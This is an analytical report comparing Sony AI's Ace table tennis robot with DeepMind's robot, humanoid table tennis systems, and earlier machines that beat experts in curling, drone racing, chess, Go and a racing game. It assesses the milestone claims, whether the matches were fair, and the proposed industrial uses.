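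Walia writes that earlier systems "such as Forpheus" simplified the game with ball launchers, limited movement or no spin, but doesn't say which of these applied to Forpheus. In any case, a robot built for long rallies should send the ball where its partner can reach it, which makes it harder to win points. Forpheus's rallies show good ball control, but not how well it would do in a match.

### Google DeepMind's arm on rails

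Google DeepMind ran the first large test of a robot in competitive matches. D'Ambrosio and colleagues mounted an off-the-shelf industrial arm on a 4-metre rail for moving sideways and a 2-metre rail for moving towards and away from the table. Like Ace, the robot had two sliding and six rotating joints, so the number of joints can't explain why Ace plays better.

The robot had 17 learned skills, 13 for rallies and 4 for returning serves. Each skill was a separate neural network with about 10,000 weights, compared with 4.5 million in Ace's 2026 policy.

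As with Ace, the training took place in simulation and used starting balls from real play, and the skills worked on the robot without retraining. The team then recorded the balls that people hit to the robot, added them to the simulation and trained the robot again. After seven rounds with more than 50 people, the robot was still improving.

D'Ambrosio and colleagues trained their robot with a different algorithm, an evolutionary method that makes random changes to a network and moves it towards the changes that work best. They had also tried Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm used to train Ace, but found it produced jerkier movements. Sony AI may have avoided this problem by having a planner smooth the path between the policy's decisions.

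A separate controller chose among the skills each time the opponent hit the ball. In a rally, it first picked forehand or backhand. It then looked up how well each skill had handled similar balls, and five hand-written rules each nominated one skill. One rule favoured fast shots, for example, and another aimed at the opponent's weaker side. The controller chose among the nominated skills at random, giving skill *i* the probability

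*pᵢ* = exp(*Hᵢ* + *Rᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*Hⱼ* + *Rⱼ*)

Here *Rᵢ* is the skill's estimated chance of returning the ball, and *Hᵢ* is a preference that rises or falls with the skill's success against this opponent. If two skills have equal preferences and estimated return chances of 80% and 60%, the controller picks the first about 55% of the time. If the first skill then keeps failing and its preference drops by 1, the controller picks it 31% of the time.

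DeepMind's robot could adapt its shot selection during a match. Sony AI doesn't describe anything similar for Ace's rallies in 2026, when Ace sampled its shots from nine options. DeepMind's older robot may have had more sophisticated tactics, but it was much worse at carrying them out.

### Twenty-nine opponents

To find opponents of different levels, D'Ambrosio and colleagues had 59 volunteers play a professional coach, who rated each as beginner, intermediate, advanced or "advanced+". They then invited 29 of the volunteers, none of whom had faced the robot before, to play it. The coach, who co-wrote the study, refereed the matches.

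The robot won 13 matches, or 45%. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against the two advanced groups. These results are consistent with seven wins in seven matches, six in 11 and none in 11, respectively. It won 72% of points against beginners, 50% against intermediate players and 34% against the advanced groups.

DeepMind's test measures a robot's overall level better than any of Ace's tests, because it covered many more people and a wide range of ability. But DeepMind recruited players locally, including from a table tennis club, so Ace's elite opponents were probably better than nearly everyone who played DeepMind's robot.

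The robot won the first game of every match against beginners and intermediate players. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suspect that people needed time to get used to an unfamiliar racket and to playing a robot, which some found loud and intimidating. In the second game, the better intermediate players began to exploit the robot's weaknesses.

Ace was also new to its professional opponents in 2026, so DeepMind's results make it more plausible that unfamiliarity gave Ace some advantage too.

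Backspin was the biggest weakness of DeepMind's robot. Its return rate fell to 50% against moderate backspin and soon to zero as the spin increased. It did better against topspin, returning 60% of balls at about 80 radians per second. Against stronger players in April 2025, Ace's return rate stayed above 75% for spins of up to 450 radians per second. The two teams estimated spin differently, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

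### How the serving rules helped the robot

DeepMind's matches mostly followed international rules, but the robot couldn't serve, so the person served every time. A point counted only if the robot returned the serve.

Under this rule, a player scored no point when the robot missed a serve completely, which took away one of a good player's main ways to win points. Players could still use a difficult serve to set up an attack, and some skilled players repeatedly tried risky serves because faults carried no penalty.

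A separate test with five players used rules closer to normal. The person hit every serve, but the turn to serve alternated every two points, and a serve could win or lose the point only on the person's turn. The robot won one of the five matches and 43% of the points.

The five players were a beginner, two intermediate players and one from each of the advanced groups. If the robot had done as well against each of them as it did against their group in the main study, it would have won about 48% of the points. The main study's serving rule therefore raised the robot's share of points by roughly five percentage points, although five matches are too few for a precise estimate. D'Ambrosio and colleagues rated the robot's ability to return serves at about beginner level.

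The robot had particular trouble returning serves, for two reasons. To protect the equipment, its software didn't let the racket get very close to the table, so it missed many low backspin serves. Ace measures spin from the ball itself, but this robot inferred the type of spin from the movement of the opponent's racket, and in a test before the matches it recognized only 40% of backspin serves.

The other special conditions probably mattered less. Both sides used rackets with short pimples on the rubber because smooth rubber was too hard to simulate, and the person's racket had lights on it for the tracking cameras. The referee replayed a point if the ball rose more than about two metres above the table, out of the robot's cameras' view. Mukai and colleagues note that Ace's holder fits any standard approved racket. Ace's opponents hit an ordinary ball.

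### Why Sony built its own arm and sensors

Peter Dürr told Sony AI that earlier projects, including DeepMind's, often used good cameras and off-the-shelf robots but did little to improve the sensing or the robot itself. Sony worked on the sensors, arm, simulator and learning method together. Mukai and colleagues know of no earlier robot designed from scratch to beat professionals.

The limits that D'Ambrosio and colleagues list in their own robot largely support this explanation. Its delay was about 100 milliseconds, five times Ace's. A ball at 20 metres per second would travel two metres before the robot responded. It also couldn't read heavy spin. The average speed of its shots ranged from 5.1 to 6.8 metres per second depending on the skill, while Ace's fastest shot in April 2025 reached 16.4. (An average and a maximum aren't directly comparable, but "fast" balls gave DeepMind's robot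 trouble in both directions. The team couldn't train a specialist skill for returning them, partly because of the hardware.)

Software also limited DeepMind's robot. It had trained on one ball at a time, so it returned to the same starting position after every shot, which wasted time it needed for fast balls. The engineers also chose the rule that kept its racket away from the table. Better hardware alone might not have been enough to beat the advanced players, but nobody has tested DeepMind's controller on an arm as fast as Ace's.

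### Humanoids learn to rally

Since 2025, much of the new research has moved to humanoids, robots with two arms and two legs. *HITTER* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that controls a Unitree G1, a general-purpose humanoid, as it plays table tennis. A planner predicts where the ball will arrive, and a network trained by reinforcement learning moves the robot's 29 joints to hit it.

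HITTER's longest rally with a person lasted 106 shots. The conditions were much easier than in Ace's matches:

- A person started every rally because the robot couldn't serve.
- The person had to avoid very short balls, which the robot couldn't reach.
- The software ignored spin, and the robot returned every ball with a flat push.
- Reflective tape covered the ball so that nine cameras around the room could track it.

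The length of the best rally also depends on how many times people try. In another test, the robot returned 24 of 26 balls (92%) that people threw to it. If it hit half of the 106 shots in the best rally, it made 53 returns in a row, which would happen about once in 70 attempts at that rate. The true rate in a friendly rally was probably higher, but a record is a weaker measure of reliability than an average.

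*PACE* (2025) describes another humanoid, which returns balls from a machine at 6 metres per second and uses one network for both the arm swing and the footwork. In *SMASH* (2026), Ren, Li and colleagues put the cameras on the robot, so their humanoid could rally outdoors without any equipment around the table. It can also crouch for low balls and smash with its whole body.

In June 2026, the Chinese company AgiBot announced that its A3 was the first full-size humanoid to play table tennis autonomously. According to People's Daily Online's *中国の人型ロボット、卓球の完全自律対戦を実現* (2026), the balls travelled at more than 5 metres per second. The A3 is 1.73 metres tall and weighs 55 kilograms. Its software, *SpikePingpong* (2025), first ran on a robot arm that returned balls from a launcher.

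On 22 August 2026, an A3 and the Olympic champion Ding Ning rallied for 20 exchanges at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Beijing News's *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026) quotes Ping Luo, the leader of the University of Hong Kong's team, as saying that Ding was "feeding" the robot to make the rally longer. Luo was still impressed because Ding's shots went much further left and right than those in training, and the robot took large steps to reach them.

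The rally is good evidence that the robot could move and keep its balance, but it doesn't show that the robot could compete with Ding. Ding, an Olympic champion, was trying to help the robot, and so may have been an easier opponent than a club player trying to win.

### Robots against robots

The Games also included the event's first table tennis competition. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, reports that 12 teams entered, while Beijing News reports 16. Every team used the same model of robot, so the competition mainly tested their software. A team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong 2–0 in the final.

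The robots had to serve for themselves within 10 seconds. A year earlier, most humanoids had needed a person to serve for them. One team cut a groove into its robot's racket hand to hold the ball, so the robot could serve one-handed, much as Ace does with its cup.

The rules still helped the robots by limiting short balls. The organizers also supplied the tracking system. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the robots used no cameras of their own and relied on ten around the table, eight overhead and two near the net. Ace also depends on outside sensors, so the tests were similar in this respect.

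Only robots took part, so the results don't show how the champions would do against people. A few months later, Xinhua's *AI vs. AI* (2026) showed two robots rallying for 142 shots at a trade fair in Shanghai. That is longer than HITTER's rally with a person, but robots that hit steady, predictable shots can make rallying easy for each other.

### The first humanoid games against a person

In October 2026, Dong, Sun and colleagues reported the humanoid test closest to Ace's in *From Hitter to Player*. A G1 played three games to 11 points against a recreational player and won 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9.

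Dong and colleagues trained the robot in stages. It first learned to send the ball to a chosen spot. Two simulated robots then rallied with each other, which gave the learner more realistic balls to return. Finally, the researchers froze this skill and trained a second network to choose which of nine areas of the table to aim for, using the opponent's position and where the previous shot had gone.

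Because the stroke-making skill stayed the same, the researchers could measure how much the choice of target mattered. In simulation, a robot using the learned tactics won 89% of points against an otherwise identical robot that always aimed at the centre, 82% against one that aimed at random, and 73% against one that always aimed as far from the opponent as possible. The last result shows that the network had learned more than just to hit away from the opponent.

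Ace seems to have chosen its shots largely at random in 2026, so better tactics might improve its results without any change to the arm. The benefit against people would probably be smaller than 82%, because the simulated opponents all had the same limits and a person can learn to anticipate shots.

The robot won 33 of the 52 points against its human opponent, which would happen about 4% of the time if the two were equally good. But the opponent was a single recreational player, the researchers don't say how they chose the three games they reported, and their model of the ball left out spin. The robot also relied on external cameras to track the ball and the player. Its result is similar to what DeepMind's robot had achieved against its weaker opponents two years earlier, but it was tested against far fewer people.

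### What legs add to the task

A humanoid has to keep its balance while it plays, whereas Ace's base runs on rails and can't fall over. When a humanoid swings its arm forward, the rest of its body recoils. Suppose a 55-kilogram robot swings 3 kilograms of arm and racket at an average of 5 metres per second. Without a push from its feet, the rest of its body would move backwards at about 0.3 metres per second. The robot has to absorb this recoil, hit the ball accurately and be ready to move again before the next shot.

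Balance also limits how fast it can move sideways. A robot with both feet on the ground starts to tip if its body accelerates faster than about

*a* = *gd* / *h*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *h* is the height of the robot's centre of mass and *d* is the horizontal distance from there to the outer edge of the foot it pushes off from. If *d* is 0.3 metres and *h* is 0.9, the limit is about 3.3 metres per second squared. At that rate, the robot needs almost 0.8 seconds to move half a metre and stop. A ball at 5 metres per second takes 0.55 seconds to cross the length of the table, and one at 20 takes 0.14.

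Stepping can get the robot into position sooner, but it then has to place its foot well and recover. In simulation, HITTER typically took up to 0.8 seconds to move up to 0.75 metres. Some teams at the Games avoided the problem by hardly moving their robots' legs. Luo's robot could jump with both feet, but he said its more varied play was less stable.

Short balls are also harder for a humanoid. Ace's base carries its arm out over the table, but a humanoid that leans too far forward may hit the table or fall. If the cameras are on its head or body, they move with every step, so the robot has to work out its own motion and the ball's at the same time. This is why Ren and colleagues' outdoor rallies were an advance, even though the play was much slower than Ace's.

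Unlike Ace, which can only play table tennis, a humanoid can also do other jobs. The humanoid teams' results don't show that they are worse engineers, because they chose a type of robot that is harder to engineer. Their robots have, however, played an easier form of the game so far.

### How far the humanoids are from Ace

The reported ball speeds in humanoid tests are mostly around 5 or 6 metres per second, while Ace returned a shot at 19.6 metres per second in April 2025. One humanoid, HITTER, returned some smashes, the quickest 0.42 seconds after the person hit the ball. If the person hit from the end of the table, that ball averaged at least 6.5 metres per second. Mukai and colleagues write that in elite play the ball often takes less than 0.25 seconds to travel between players.

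Spin widens the gap. Topspin can pull a ball down by more than the width of a racket in a quarter of a second, so a robot that ignores spin could miss the ball unless it corrects its prediction during the flight. A friendly partner can avoid this by hitting flat balls, but an elite player would use spin on almost every shot.

The table compares the main tests. In the competitive ones, at least one side was trying to win points.

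| Robot | Opponents | Type of play | Serves | Ball, racket and tracking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forpheus | People, including skilled players | Cooperative | Not part of the test | Models of flight and rebound | Long rallies |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 29 people, from beginner to advanced+ | Competitive | Always by the person, with no direct points | Special rackets with short pimples | Won 13 of 29 matches |
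| HITTER, 2025 | People | Cooperative | By a person | Taped ball, nine outside cameras, no spin in the model | Rally of 106 shots |
| AgiBot A3, August 2026 | Ding Ning | Cooperative | Not part of the test | Ten outside cameras | Rally of 20 exchanges |
| Humanoid Games, August 2026 | Other A3 robots | Competitive | By the robots, within 10 seconds | Ten outside cameras | Peking University team won the final 2–0 |
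| Dong and colleagues, October 2026 | One recreational player | Competitive | Fixed target | Outside tracking, no spin in the model | Won three reported games |
| Ace, April 2025 | Five elite players and two professionals | Competitive | By both sides | Ordinary ball and racket, 12 outside sensors | Won 3 of 7 matches |
| Ace, February to April 2026 | Nine professionals, eight of them with published scores | Competitive | By both sides | Ordinary ball and racket, 12 outside sensors | Beat eight of the nine players; won 17 of the 24 matches with published scores |

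Ace won 43% of its matches in 2025, compared with 45% for DeepMind's robot, even though Ace was clearly better. Ace's opponents were much stronger than DeepMind's, and they could win points with their serves. The unbeaten record of Dong and colleagues' robot is even less comparable with Ace's.

### Whether Ace was the first to beat elite players

Torrente and colleagues describe the matches of April 2025 as the first in which a robot outcompeted elite players in umpired games. They work for Sony AI, but research by its competitors supports the claim. In 2024, D'Ambrosio and colleagues knew of no earlier robot that had played the full competitive game against people it hadn't played before, and their own robot lost to every advanced player it faced. The humanoid projects that followed didn't test their robots in matches against elite players.

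Ace was probably the first robot to beat elite table tennis players. A company's robot could have done so earlier in a private test, but table tennis has been a popular challenge in robotics for four decades, and a team that had beaten elite players would have had good reason to announce it.

The claim therefore holds if "beat elite players" means winning some matches against them. Winning three matches out of five doesn't show that Ace was better than elite players as a group. Ace also seems to have been the first robot to win a match against a professional, in December 2025, since no other project has reported such a win.

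No later system had matched Ace in published tests as of early December 2026. Dong and colleagues, who had the most competitive result with a humanoid robot, write that Ace's matches against elite and professional players went beyond earlier work. They say they still need to test their own robot against more people and different playing styles.

The humanoids are improving quickly, though. AgiBot's table tennis project began only in April 2026, and its robots were serving and playing whole matches by August. The Peking University team took about ten days to move its software from an arm on rails to a humanoid. A team at Tsinghua University adapted its system to the A3 in less than a month and won its group at the Games, according to Beijing Daily's *不到一个月从“小白”到“高手” 人形机器人这样打好乒乓球* (2026).

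To show that it has caught up with Ace, one of these robots would have to play people of known ability who can serve as they like, use heavy spin and aim short. Longer rallies wouldn't be enough evidence. A simple first step would be to repeat DeepMind's study with a humanoid and see whether it wins a match against the advanced players.

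## The claim that Ace is a milestone and the objections to it

In its April 2026 release, Sony AI claims that Ace is the first robot to achieve "human, expert-level play in a commonly played competitive sport in the physical world". Most of these words narrow the claim:

- "Expert-level" excludes robots that had beaten only amateurs, such as Google DeepMind's. It doesn't require a win over a champion.
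- "Commonly played" excludes drone racing, in which an autonomous drone had already beaten world champions.
- "Competitive" excludes robots that had only kept up friendly rallies.
- "In the physical world" excludes programs that play chess, Go or video games.

Sony AI has also made broader claims. In the same release, it introduces Ace as the first robot to beat elite players in "competitive physical sport", without limiting the claim to common sports. Peter Stone told Sony AI that Ace gave the first expert-level demonstration "across any sport—not just table tennis". These claims are hard to defend because a curling robot and a racing drone had beaten experts years earlier.

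Nature's publisher was more careful, with Nature Asia reporting only that the researchers "suggest" their findings are an important milestone. Nature also ran a commentary with the study, titled *Robot can beat elite players at table tennis*, and the match results fully support that statement.

### Robots that beat experts before Ace

In curling, players slide heavy stones along ice towards a target. *An adaptive deep reinforcement learning framework enables curling robots with human-like performance* (2020) reports that a robot called Curly won three of four official matches against expert teams. Its opponents could block its path or knock its stones away, so Curly had to respond to what they did.

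Scientific American's *Watch a Robot AI Beat World-Class Curling Competitors* adds that nobody used brooms. Curlers normally sweep the ice in front of a moving stone to change how far it slides and how much it curves, so Curly mostly played a reduced version of the game. Its match against the reserve squad of South Korea's national wheelchair team was closer to the real sport, because wheelchair curling has no sweeping. Curling also gives players plenty of time to think between throws.

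Drone racing is a more serious challenge to Sony AI's claim to a "first". Pilots wear headsets that show the view from their drone's camera and race each other through a series of gates. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flew itself using only its onboard sensors and computer. Swift raced three human champions and won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Vanover was the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion.

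Kaufmann and colleagues claimed that their racing drone, Swift, was the first autonomous mobile robot to perform at world-champion level in a real-world competitive sport. Sony AI's claim holds only because drone racing isn't "commonly played". The qualifier has some merit, because many more people play table tennis than race drones, so an expert table tennis player has had to outdo more rivals. But unlike Swift, Ace hasn't beaten people at the top of its sport.

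A better reason to treat Ace as something new is that its opponent decides the speed, spin and placement of every ball it has to return. Swift, by contrast, had no information about where the other drone was, and it flew as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in two it was slower. The human pilot could get in its way, but the races mainly tested who could fly the course faster.

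According to O'Brien, a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than the human world record three days before the Ace study came out. The race doesn't undermine Sony AI's claim to a "first", since Ace had beaten elite players a year earlier. But running is at least as common as table tennis, and a runner can set a record without reacting to anyone, so the race suggests that being "commonly played" isn't what makes Ace's task hard.

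In June 2026, Sony AI dropped "commonly played" from its claim and claimed the first wins by an autonomous robot over professionals "in an adversarial sport under official rules". "Adversarial" describes Ace's achievement better, but the new claim is less secure because drone racers can also obstruct each other, so their sport could reasonably be called adversarial too.

### Comparison with chess, Go and a racing game

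Sony AI places Ace in a series of landmarks that includes Deep Blue, AlphaGo and its own Gran Turismo Sophy. The company dates Deep Blue's victory to 1998, but IBM's *Deep Blue* gives May 1997. The table adds Swift and Curly. "Interfere" here means that the opponent's actions can change what the machine has to do next.

| System | Contest | Opponents and result | Physical? | Could opponents interfere? |
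|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Chess | Beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, 3.5–2.5 | No | Yes, with every move |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Go | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 | No | Yes, with every move |
| Curly, 2020 | Curling without brooms | Won three of four matches against expert teams | Yes | Yes, between its throws |
| Gran Turismo Sophy, 2022 | Racing video game | Beat four of the best players 104–52 on points | No | Yes, throughout the race |
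| Swift, 2023 | Drone racing | Won 15 of 25 races against three champions | Yes | A little, by getting in the way |
| Ace, 2025–26 | Table tennis | Won three of five matches against elite players, later beat several professionals | Yes | Yes, with every shot |

Ace is the only system in the table that played a physical sport against a skilled opponent who could interfere several times a minute and who left it only a fraction of a second to respond. This combination makes it a landmark, regardless of how many people play table tennis.

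A contest is much harder when opponents can interfere with each other, as Gran Turismo Sophy's races against people showed. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes two events in 2021 in which four copies of the program raced the same four drivers on the same tracks. The human drivers won the first event 86–70, even though Sophy had qualified for the last race with a solo lap almost 1.5 seconds faster than theirs.

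The developers traced part of the problem to Sophy's training. It had rarely practised with a car 40 to 80 metres ahead, and it slowed down needlessly when one was there. It had also trained against programs that couldn't catch up once they fell behind, so it hadn't learned to hold off a driver who was overtaking. When Tomoaki Yamanaka made a pass on the final lap, Sophy braked and let him go. After 111 days of changes, including better practice opponents, Sophy won the rematch 104–52.

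Sophy's rematch is more informative than most of Ace's results because the drivers, cars and tracks stayed the same and the main change was to the program. Ace's improvement between 2025 and 2026 is harder to measure because almost all its professional opponents were different too. Sophy's first defeat also suggests a risk for Ace, whose April 2025 rally networks learned to return single shots and never practised against an opponent who was trying to win.

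### Ace hasn't beaten the best players

Google called Lee Sedol the best Go player of the past decade, and Kasparov held the world title when he lost. The highest-ranked player Ace had beaten by June 2026 was 26th in the world among women, and Ace had lost three times to a man ranked 357th.

The strength of the opponents matters more here than the margin of victory. Deep Blue won two games against Kasparov, lost one and drew three. A program exactly as good as Lee would win at least four of five games against him about 19% of the time, and a drone exactly as good as its rivals would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time. These scores don't prove that the machines were better than the people they played, but a machine that can compete evenly with a world champion is among the best in the world. By the same reasoning, Ace's three wins in five matches put it among elite players who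 don't play in a professional league.

Heise reports that Stone compares Ace to Deep Blue. Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, would be a closer comparison. IBM describes Deep Thought as the first program to defeat a grandmaster, a holder of the highest title in chess. Two of its developers joined IBM in 1989 and needed another eight years to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue lost its first match to him 4–2 in 1996, after winning the opening game.

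The same step took much less time in Go. Google revealed in January 2016 that AlphaGo could beat a professional, and AlphaGo beat Lee that March. These examples are therefore a poor guide to how soon a robot might beat the world's best table tennis players. Unlike the board game programs, Ace is also limited by the strength of its arm, which faster computers don't increase.

Sony AI is open about this gap, and "expert-level" is a fair description of a robot that beats professionals outside the very top. The comparison with Deep Blue is reasonable if it means that Ace did something new for a robot, but misleading if it suggests that Ace has overtaken the best human players.

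### Whether the matches were fair

John Billingsley, who started the first robot table tennis contest in 1983, raised a different objection. He told O'Brien he didn't want to belittle the achievement, but said Sony had "gone at the task mob-handed, and used sledgehammer techniques". According to O'Brien, Billingsley thinks Ace's all-seeing vision makes it hard for a person with two eyes to stand a chance.

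Michael Spranger answers part of this by saying that the team kept Ace's speed and reach comparable to those of an athlete who trains at least 20 hours a week, so that it would have to win through skill. The evidence mostly supports him. In April 2025, Ace's fastest shot was slower than the fastest one it returned. Walia writes that professionals could exploit limits in its reach and speed, which suggests that the arm is not superhuman.

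But Billingsley objected to the sensing, and limits on the arm don't address that. Ace watches the ball from many angles and measures its spin directly, while a player sees it from one side. Its delay of about 20 milliseconds is also far shorter than a person's reaction time. Peter Dürr told Dunham that Ace is "superhuman" both at reading spin and at reacting.

These advantages let Ace avoid part of what makes table tennis hard for people, because it can usually wait to see the ball instead of guessing. Spranger didn't want a machine that won on speed alone without really playing. A milder version of that objection could apply to Ace, since it hardly needs to anticipate.

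Spranger also said that Ace should win through AI, decision-making and tactics and, "to some extent, skill". Nearly the opposite happened. In many games Ace chose its type of shot more or less at random, and it won because it could play those shots well.

Even with good sensing, Ace lost to people in four of the seven matches in April 2025. In simulation, a policy without spin measurements returned most of the recorded shots, so much of Ace's ability doesn't seem to depend on its most unusual sensors.

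### Stricter standards in drone racing

Drone racing researchers have applied a stricter standard to the same problem. Before Swift, some drones had approached expert speed by using motion-capture cameras around the course. Kaufmann and colleagues call it unfair to compare those drones with human pilots, who see only the video from their drone's camera. By this standard, Ace's matches were also unfair.

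Swift flew with its own sensors, in a drone with the same weight, shape and propulsion as the pilots' drones. The pilots had a week to practise on the track. Kaufmann and colleagues listed the remaining differences. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220, and it could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. But the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many frames per second as Swift's.

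A later drone met an even stricter standard. In April 2025, the month of Ace's first published matches, a drone from TU Delft beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It had a single forward-facing camera, and the event's organizers designed both the drone and the track. TU Delft contrasts this with Swift, which raced in a laboratory under conditions its developers controlled. Sony likewise built the court Ace plays on.

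Outside cameras are normal in robot table tennis, though. The humanoids that competed in Beijing in August 2026 relied on ten cameras around the table, according to Global Times.

The matches show that a machine can play table tennis at an expert level, if the cameras count as part of the machine. But they can't show whether Ace would play better than a person who had the same information and the same time to react.

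Sony AI could find out how much Ace owes to its fast reactions by having it play the same opponents with and without a delay in its sensor data of, say, 50 or 100 milliseconds. A delay equal to a person's full reaction time would be too harsh, because people make up for slow reactions by watching the opponent's body, whereas Ace's April 2025 rally networks received no information about the opponent.

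### The size of the effort

"Mob-handed" means "in a large group", and Billingsley's remark is accurate in that sense. Besides Dürr, Spranger and Stone, Sony AI names 29 people in its photographs of the project team, and they used custom hardware and sensors from another Sony company. TU Delft lists nine people on the team that won in Abu Dhabi.

Stone's explanation for Ace's success partly supports Billingsley. He told Sony AI that none of the earlier attempts had "a robot that was as good, or tracking that was as good". If Ace succeeded because of better equipment, its success is partly due to money and engineering effort, and it shows less about progress in machine learning than a win with ordinary equipment would.

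Sony AI replies that no single component was enough and that the contribution was making them all work together. This is a good defence of Ace as engineering. The learned policy also had to be good, because it, rather than the fast cameras and arm, determines how Ace swings.

Deep Blue was open to the same criticism. It examined 200 million chess positions per second on 32 processors, which IBM describes as brute force. Few people would deny that it was a landmark, though many would question how much it revealed about human thinking. Heavy investment doesn't disqualify Ace as the first robot of its kind either, but it makes the result harder for other laboratories to repeat.

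### What table tennis leaves out

Jan Peters, a robotics professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called the work impressive but said that table tennis leaves other problems unsolved, such as handling objects.

Hitting a ball is very different from handling household objects. A racket touches the ball for only about a millisecond, so Ace has to get the racket's position, angle and speed right at one moment and doesn't need a sense of touch. A robot that picks up a glass or folds a shirt is in contact with the object for seconds and has to keep adjusting its grip, often without knowing how heavy, slippery or soft the object is.

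Table tennis is unusually predictable in other ways. The table never moves, and Sony AI could fit its simulator to one combination of ball, blade and rubber. Ace has become extremely good at hitting a ball that always has the same size and weight, but Walia, who is enthusiastic about Ace, writes that the real challenge in manufacturing is adaptability, which includes "handling irregular objects".

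This is a strong objection to any claim that Ace has solved robotics in general, but a weaker one to Sony AI's milestone claim, which is about sport. Deep Blue didn't have to recognize or pick up chess pieces, and its win was still important for what it showed.

Stone's comparison with the Apollo programme places Ace's value in technology that others can reuse. That fits easily with Peters's view, since better tracking and training methods could help with object handling even though Ace doesn't do any. But in the April release Stone also says that expert-level performance under these conditions "opens the door to an entirely new class of real-world applications", a larger claim that Ace's results don't yet support.

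### Proposed uses in factories and services

Dürr told Dunham that similar techniques could work in manufacturing, service robots, sports, entertainment and "safety-critical physical domains". Sony AI also mentions assistive robots and rehabilitation. In its accounts of Ace, Sony AI doesn't describe testing the technology in any of these areas.

Manufacturing is one of the more plausible suggestions. Spranger told O'Brien that many factory robots are already very fast but repeat the same path. Ace shows that a robot can move very fast and still adjust to an object whose path it doesn't know in advance. A company might use that ability to catch or sort identical parts that arrive at irregular speeds and angles. Handling parts of many different shapes would be much harder, for the reasons Peters gives.

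Reliability would be a problem even for simple tasks. A table tennis player can miss often and still win easily. In one of its most convincing results, Ace lost 19 of the 63 points it played against Miu Hirano, or 30%. A factory robot that handles 10,000 parts a day would make one mistake a day even if it succeeded 99.99% of the time. In a safety-critical job, a single mistake could injure someone. Sony AI says its research "lays the groundwork" for robots that operate safely and reliably, but the matches tested whether Ace could beat people, which requires much less reliability.

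Walia thinks Ace points towards robots that can safely share a space with people. Most industrial robots work behind barriers because they can't respond quickly enough to unexpected human behaviour. Ace's fast reactions might help, but its matches provide little evidence of this because players had to stay on their own side of the table. A robot working near people must also be able to stop quickly. Ace's racket, moving at 20 metres per second, travels another 40 centimetres before the robot begins to respond to something new, and the arm then has to brake.

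Ace also benefits from a prepared court with carefully positioned cameras, which home and hospital robots would not have. A robot that helps a patient out of bed would need to carry most of its sensors, work in changing light and cope with furniture that has been moved. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Swift, whose vision can fail if the surroundings look different from those in its training.

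After a win like this, people often predict that the technology will be widely useful. Google wrote in 2016 that it hoped to apply AlphaGo's methods to other challenges, and TU Delft suggests that faster drones could deliver blood samples and defibrillators. Such predictions sometimes come true. IBM says that Deep Blue's architecture was later used in financial modelling, data mining and drug development, although the machine went to a museum. IBM has an interest in saying so, but its account fits Stone's view that the methods can matter more than the machine.

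Ace's most immediate use would be as a practice partner, which Hirano thought even top table tennis players might want. This use requires the fewest changes because Ace would do the same task in the same kind of room.

### Possible military uses

After reporting Spranger's hopes for manufacturing, O'Brien writes that it is "not hard to imagine" how such fast and perceptive hardware could be useful in war. Sony AI doesn't mention this use, and O'Brien doesn't cite a military project or an expert.

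The concern is reasonable for some of Ace's components. Software and mirrors that keep a small, fast object in view could help a weapon track a target or a defensive system intercept one. The complete robot would be little use on a battlefield, since it runs on rails and relies on cameras fixed around a court to detect a ball of a known colour. Racing drones would probably be easier to adapt, because they carry their own sensors and already fly at high speed without a pilot.
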